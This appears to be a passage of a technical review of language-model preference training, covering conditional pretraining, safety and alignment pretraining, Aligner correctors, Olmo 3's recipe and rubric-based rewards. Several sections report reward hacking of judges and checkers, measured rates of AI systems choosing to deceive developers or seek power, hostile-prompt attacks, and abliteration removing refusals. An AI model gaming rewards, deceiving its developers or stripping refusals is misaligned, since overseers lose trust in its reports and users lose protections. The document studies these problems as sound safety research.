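Conditional training removes the reinforcement learning but keeps a scoring function. For offensive text, the scorer was a classifier trained on online comments. For the other two tasks, it was mostly a set of fixed rules, so "human preferences" describes it only loosely. Unlike in the standard pipeline, the scorer rates text from the training corpus rather than the policy's own output, so the policy can't learn by trial and error to produce replies that the scorer overrates. But the same scorers also graded the finished models, so the evaluation can't detect any kind of bad text that a scorer misses.

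### Feedback from the start or only at the end

The researchers also took models with ordinary pretraining and applied the scores only to the last half or the last tenth of the training data. Conditional training from the start ended at 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered only the last half of the data and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The gap was wider under hostile prompts, where a model with feedback from the start needed ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to reach the level a fine-tuned model reached after one.

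Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the models that got feedback earlier also got more of it, with at least twice as many scored tokens, so the gain could come from the amount of feedback rather than its timing. They also left the standard pipeline out of the comparison. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but dropped it because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning, and that result may be due more to their setup than to the method.

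### Conditioning or reinforcement learning

Some critics of RLHF prefer conditioning for a more general reason. A pretrained model is a well-calibrated predictor, and a developer can use it to predict what text would follow under a given condition. On this view, reinforcement learning damages the model's predictions by turning it into an agent that steers text towards whatever earns reward. Such an agent might steer every story towards a wedding party because wedding parties score well, while a conditioned model should only write the kind of good text that people write.

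Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also a form of conditioning, because its optimum is a Bayesian update of the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues showed this in their earlier paper on KL penalties. The update in effect conditions the model on its text being "good", where the probability that a given text is good is proportional to exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps.

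In the earlier example with three replies, reinforcement learning loses variety because it combines a graded score with a weak penalty. The reference probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. If only B and C pass the threshold, a perfect predictor that starts from the "good" token gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for good replies and 0 for bad ones has almost the same optimum when β is 0.1. But with the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the same β gives C almost all the probability. A developer could therefore avoid the loss of variety without giving up reinforcement learning.

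In practice the penalty is usually weak, as it was for InstructGPT, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. The equivalence also holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. So the critics are wrong about the principle but have a fair complaint about how developers apply it.

Korbak defends staying close to the pretrained model on the grounds that web text already reflects a good deal of human knowledge and values. The reward model then has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is easier than judging arbitrary text. He accepts that this matters less for a model that acts in the world, because the developer may want it to settle on the single best action.

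Conditioning has its own weakness, because the control token is only one piece of evidence about what comes next. In the tests with hostile prompts, every method's scores worsened throughout the ten rounds. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates the general problem using a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model must infer the source from the preceding text, so a few Reddit-like sentences from a user can make it write like Reddit. The paper proposes replacing the two tokens with a large set of features and supplying them through a separate encoder, so that the text can't change them.

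### Safety pretraining since 2025

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, at 5% of positions. During generation, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers also rewrote unsafe pages with explanations and added moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests.

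All their models refused nearly every harmful request after safety fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
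| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including the warning tag | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because the filtered data had no examples of the kind of request the model was supposed to refuse. This is consistent with the argument for conditional training, which keeps bad text and labels it.

Maini and colleagues also report that the success rate was about 8% with the tag in pretraining and about 30% with it only in fine-tuning. The tag's timing probably explains only part of this difference, because the 8% seems to come from the full recipe, while the 30% came from a model with ordinary pretraining. The other data changes had already brought the rate down to 20%.

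Preferences can also enter pretraining through synthetic documents, without a scorer for the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had language models write millions of documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deceive their developers. The researchers expressed their preferences by choosing which action the AI takes. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

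Given two possible actions, a model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, and a model also trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data only reduced the rate to 31%. The added documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents. After both models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

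The last comparison is a little unfair to post-training, because its safety data covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The extra documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

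Preferences may not have to enter at the start of training. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the final 1% of training, using about a tenth as many, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time depends on how the model generates text. Starting immediately worked best with a search like the one that avoids the warning tag, but with ordinary sampling it was better to wait until at least 20% of the way through pretraining.

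*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts short safety reflections between ordinary sentences, on the theory that a model can pick up unsafe behaviour even from harmless text. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this made both prompt-based and fine-tuning attacks less successful.

Pretraining of this kind supplements later preference training. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content from the pretraining data, then training a separate safety model and distilling its behaviour into the final model.

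### Aligner: a second model that edits the first

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged. A smaller model takes the question and the original model's answer and writes a better answer for the user. Because the smaller model needs only text, it also works with models that a developer can reach only through a paid interface.

To build the training data, the researchers collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4 then wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama 2 70B 7%. Answers that already met the researchers' principles stayed as they were, which may account for the rest. The result was about 50,000 triples of question, answer and correction. The training loss for each is

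loss = −log P(correction | question, answer).

Before this, the corrector learns to copy answers unchanged as a warm-up. It then has to learn only when and how to change an answer, which Ji and colleagues argue is easier than answering from scratch. Zhou and colleagues train their text-writing reward model on a very similar task, but they use its corrections to score the policy's tokens, whereas Aligner's corrections go straight to the user.

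One corrector with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of 11 models. Averaged over two sets of mostly harmful questions, the gain was 21.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness. For GPT-4, the gains were 17.5% and 26.9%. Each gain is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so without ties, a gain of 21.9% means the corrected answer won 61% of comparisons. Truthfulness hardly changed, rising 4.0% on average and falling 1.2% for GPT-4. The paper's headline figure of 68.9% for helpfulness comes from two other tests, of empathy and of summarising conversations.

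The corrector made the answers of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model 6.6% less helpful on one of the two question sets. Some of the large gains elsewhere may reflect longer answers. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length after correction, and it had some of the biggest gains in helpfulness. Length can't explain all the gains, because the Llama 2 models' answers became shorter. GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections and judged most of the results, though human judges gave similar figures in a smaller check.

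Ji and colleagues also compared Alpaca-7B's corrected answers with those of the same model trained with RLHF or DPO. The corrector beat RLHF by 24.4% in helpfulness and 21.9% in harmlessness. It beat DPO by 49.1% in helpfulness but only 0.1% in harmlessness.

An original answer and its correction can also serve as a preference pair for training the original model. Fine-tuning Alpaca-7B to imitate the corrections raised helpfulness by 14.0% and harmlessness by 63.7%. Running DPO on the pairs raised harmlessness by 57.1% but cut helpfulness by 51.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to overcautious answers. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, since a correction often repeats much of the original answer.

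### What the corrector costs at run time

Training a corrector takes few resources because its size doesn't depend on the original model's. Ji and colleagues estimate that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11.25 times as many training resources with DPO as with their 7-billion-parameter corrector, and 22.5 times as many with RLHF.

But the developer has to run the corrector on every request. If writing time is roughly proportional to model size and the corrected answer is as long as the original, a 7-billion-parameter corrector adds about a tenth to the time a 70-billion-parameter model takes, and doubles the time for a 7-billion-parameter model. The corrector also can't start until the first answer is finished, so the user sees nothing in the meantime.

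*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, copying sentences that are good enough and rewriting the others. The original model continues from the corrected text, so an early mistake is less likely to spoil the rest of the answer, and the original model does more of the work.

### Reusing labels and changing preferences

Both designs reuse labels well. Scores for a pretraining corpus are a fixed dataset, so a developer can produce them once and use them in many training runs, as Korbak points out. However, producing them takes many more scorer calls than RLHF, because the scorer has to rate the whole corpus. A corrector trained on preference labels can be used with other models without any new training, as the results on 11 models show.

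The corrector is much better when preferences change. To apply a new standard, a developer may only need to change the corrector's instructions, or else collect new corrections and retrain that small model. When Ji and colleagues told a trained corrector to put empathy first, the empathy of its corrected GPT-4 answers improved by a further 17.7%. *Aligners* (2024) trains a separate corrector for each criterion, along with classifiers that help decide which ones an answer needs, so a developer could replace one criterion without changing the others.

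With conditional training, changing the standard requires rescoring the corpus and pretraining again. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Adding documents near the end of training would take much less compute. Another option, suggested in the online discussion of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, is to experiment with fine-tuning first and pretrain with feedback only once the reward model is settled.

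### What survives later fine-tuning

Applying preferences during pretraining should have the advantage when someone fine-tunes the model later, and Maini and colleagues' results after mathematics training support this. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which teaches a model its intended character from the start of pretraining, found that many of the benefits were removed by further training, and also by abliteration, which disables refusals by editing the model's parameters. Mixing 5% safety data into the further training recovered most of the benefits lost to that training, so early preferences may last only if developers keep reinforcing them.

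Fine-tuning the original model doesn't change the corrector's parameters. The corrector should also keep working if the new answers aren't too unfamiliar, since it already handles models trained in very different ways. However, anyone who has the original model's parameters can run that model without the corrector and get its harmful answers.

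## A recipe that combines layouts: Olmo 3

Many developers now use several layouts in sequence. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ai2 published its training data, code and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe.

Ai2 announced the models on 20 November 2025 and added Olmo 3.1 three weeks later, including a version with a longer final stage. A 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 is far behind today's best, but Ai2 doesn't seem to have published a newer recipe of this kind. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, covers small base models.

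Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

### Three stages and their gains

For supervised fine-tuning, the Think models trained on about 2.25 million examples. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the example answers, whereas contractors wrote InstructGPT's by hand. For programming problems and prompts with precise instructions, the researchers used programs to check the answers and discard those that failed.

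DPO used 200,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, with roughly 30,000 each for mathematics and following precise instructions, 23,000 for programming and 21,000 for general chat. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter Think model's scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
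|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO and the first round of reinforcement learning each added about two points on average, but they improved different skills. DPO helped most with chat and programming but slightly hurt the model's ability to follow precise instructions, which reinforcement learning then greatly improved. Reinforcement learning also gradually undid DPO's gain in chat, and Olmo 3.1 ended with the same AlpacaEval score the model had before DPO.

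The Instruct model gained much more because it started lower. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Think model with different training stages left out. Its average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning therefore overlap only slightly. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. After DPO, the model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts.

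### Preference pairs that nobody compared

Each preference pair for the Think models contains two replies to the same prompt, one from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model's reply always counts as preferred, and no person or AI judge compares the two. This is called delta learning because the difference in quality between the replies is supposed to matter, not how good either one is.

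The clearest evidence for this comes from training on the same replies in two ways. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's replies lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs that included them raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the replies were worse than the data the model had already learned from. That is a little surprising, since Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

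*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that even the preferred replies can come from a weak model. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.4 points higher on average when trained with preferred replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than with its original preference data, whose preferred replies were of much higher quality. With preferred replies from a small Llama model, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at school mathematics than the model being trained.

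The formula for DPO's optimum helps to explain this. Let s(y) be the probability that the stronger model writes reply y, and w(y) the probability that the weaker one does. If each model wrote one of two replies, the odds that the stronger one wrote A are s(A) · w(B) to s(B) · w(A). The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the reward

r(y) = log(s(y)/w(y)),

and with unlimited data the optimal policy is

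π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (s(y)/w(y))^(1/β).

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy towards the stronger model's own distribution. DPO instead starts from the reference policy and moves it in the direction in which the stronger model differs from the weaker one. Suppose that the stronger model answers a kind of question correctly 80% of the time, the weaker one 40% and the policy already 90%. Supervised fine-tuning would bring the policy down to 80%. If we treat all correct replies as one reply and all wrong ones as another, and set β to 1, DPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (0.8/0.4)/(0.2/0.6) = 6. The odds rise from 9:1 to 54:1, so the policy would answer correctly 98% of the time.

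But the formula also amplifies every other difference between the two models, including length. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs for the Instruct models, the preferred reply was at least 564 tokens longer. The researchers therefore limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat pairs. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter reasoning fit more easily into the 8,000 tokens allowed.

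Too much delta learning also hurts performance. AlpacaEval and logic puzzle scores stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the number of pairs, much as one would use early stopping to limit over-optimisation.

The preferred reply in this data is always the one the larger model wrote, even when it is the worse of the two, so "preference" is a misleading word. On the ten benchmarks, the larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1. If these were the chances of a correct answer, and the two models made mistakes independently, only the larger model would be right in 54% of pairs and only the smaller one in 6%. In the other 40%, both would be right or both wrong, and the replies would differ in other ways, such as style or length.

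Any human preferences in these pairs come second-hand from whatever feedback the Qwen developers used, so asking whether the annotators disagreed or whom they represented makes little sense. DPO still works because its loss doesn't depend on where a label comes from, but the result is better evidence about learning skills than about learning human values.

The Instruct models also learned from pairs of replies that a GPT model judged. Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve their older dataset by using a newer judge and having stronger models write the replies, but this didn't help. They suspected that all the replies had become too good to differ much. The table shows the results with a 7-billion-parameter development model.

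| Preference data for DPO | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older dataset, from Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst reply rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Combining the two sources gave the best result, so actually comparing responses seems to add something that the size rule misses. However, about two-thirds of the gain from adding judged pairs to delta learning comes from one benchmark, BigBench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that benchmark, the gain is only one point.

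### A checker in place of the reward model

In the last stage, programs replace the reward model wherever they can. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that Lambert traces to Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model. Olmo 3 uses three kinds of checker:

- For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing it, and gives 1 or 0.
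- For programming, it runs the code on test cases. The researchers tried rewarding the share of tests passed and rewarding only a perfect result.
- For precise instructions, functions check each constraint in the prompt, and the reply gets 1 only if it meets them all.

The training algorithm is a modified version of GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are correct, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each wrong one gets −0.375. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Olmo 3's training system replaces such groups with others.

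Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. Unlike a learned reward model, a mathematics checker stays accurate however unusual the working is, so there is less need for a penalty. They report that removing the penalty didn't cause over-optimisation.

Their other results suggest that checkers can still be over-optimised. A checker for precise instructions doesn't measure whether a reply is any good. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs without commas, three useless paragraphs without commas would pass. When the researchers trained only on such prompts, scores for following instructions rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat, largely prevented this. Lambert describes verifiable rewards as having no proxy objective, which is fair for mathematics answers but overstated for lists of constraints.

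A control experiment tested whether the gains came from the checkers. Earlier studies had found that some models improve even with random rewards, perhaps because they saw the test questions during pretraining and the extra training helps them produce the answers. Ettinger and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model random rewards of 0 or 1, and none of its benchmark scores improved. With real rewards, the same base model became much better at mathematics, even without supervised fine-tuning or DPO beforehand.

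The method takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every attempt. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the researchers used 20 machines to generate them and eight to train on them. According to Lambert, the full run for Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 chips, and the model was still improving when the team had to stop.

### When no program can check the answer

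For prompts with no single correct answer, Olmo 3's training uses Qwen3 32B as a judge to score each reply from 0 to 1. The judge also receives a reference answer if the dataset includes one. It serves as a reward model, but Ai2 didn't train it on human comparisons.

Rubric-based rewards score a reply against written criteria, usually different ones for each prompt, which leaves less to the judge's discretion than a single overall score does. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model reads a prompt and seven replies, ordered from best to worst, and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning. In a simple scheme, a judge decides which criteria a reply meets, adds up their weights and divides by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, a reply that meets the first and third criteria scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

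Rubrics make it easier to see why a reply scored well, and they are as easy to change as any AI judge's instructions. But someone still has to write good criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) measured how much this matters by training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by experts. It compared its own refined rubrics with those from the strongest earlier method and kept the rest of the training the same. On 500 new prompts, the refined rubrics raised the average score under the experts' criteria by 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). The comparison doesn't show whether either set of rubrics would beat a learned reward model trained for the same task.

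The choice of judge can also inflate the measured gains from rubric-based training. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores the replies during training and then judges the finished models on all four benchmarks. A policy that learned to exploit this judge's weaknesses would score well both in training and on the benchmarks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats such reward hacking as a known problem of rubric-based training and proposes a different kind of rubric to reduce it.

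*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons to train the model that writes the rubrics. People's choices reach the policy through written criteria and a judge instead of a single learned score.

DeepSeek organises its training differently. According to the model card for DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, the company first trained separate expert models for different fields, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a single model learns to match the experts' predictions on text it generates. This resembles self-distillation, except that the teachers are other models.

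For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, a language model that assesses replies in text. According to Kili Technology, a company that sells training data, this model replaces the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, and needs less human annotation, though its training still relies on rubric-guided data. jianyuh (2026) also describes this use of a generative reward model in technical notes on DeepSeek-V4. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4 both use a language model as the judge where no checker is available, but DeepSeek trains its judge for this purpose, while Ai2 only prompts one.

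### DPO for a research agent

Reinforcement learning costs even more for an agent that searches the web, because each attempt involves many paid searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 50 steps of GRPO with such an agent, which took 20 to 30 minutes per step and about $350 in searches overall. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, also called OffSeeker, with only supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

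OffSeeker was first trained on 33,000 successful attempts by stronger models. It then made several attempts at each new task, and a language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave four preference pairs per task. Removing ties left about 21,000 pairs. Unlike delta learning, this method used a judge and took every attempt from the model being trained.

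DPO improved OffSeeker's score on all six benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average. The score rose from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 24.2 to 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, whose questions require facts that are hard to find online. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from supervised fine-tuning.

The results support the modest claim in the paper's subtitle that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need". WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, beat OffSeeker on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. But online training can achieve far more, as when it raised WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp, while another agent, DeepDive, slipped from 15.7 to 15.1. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues count OffSeeker's search costs during training as zero, although collecting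 the original attempts required searches on the live web.

Simulation can also avoid those costs. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.

### What published recipes leave out

It is unclear exactly how much each stage of Olmo 3's recipe contributes, even though the recipe is unusually open. The test that left out stages in turn trained each version only once. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to 1.5 points on a single benchmark, and repeating the training would probably add more variation. DPO alone scored 0.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, but that difference could be chance.

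The researchers also chose settings and checkpoints partly by their scores on the same set of benchmarks, which can inflate the gains. They sometimes relied on informal "vibe tests" too, and another team couldn't reproduce those choices from the data and code. Their main comparisons don't include a version with a separate reward model fitted to the same preference pairs, so they show that DPO helped but not whether it was better than two-stage training.

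These gaps have practical causes. Ettinger and colleagues say their reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive for them to test every dataset and algorithm. They developed the prompt mix on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one without retuning it. A stage may therefore be in the recipe because it worked at a smaller scale or in combination with other choices, even if something simpler would have worked as well.

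Other developers disclose less. DeepSeek lets anyone download DeepSeek-V4, but NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about their preference data or how they use it, so outsiders can't tell, for example, how many human comparisons they still collect or whether they fit separate reward models to that data.
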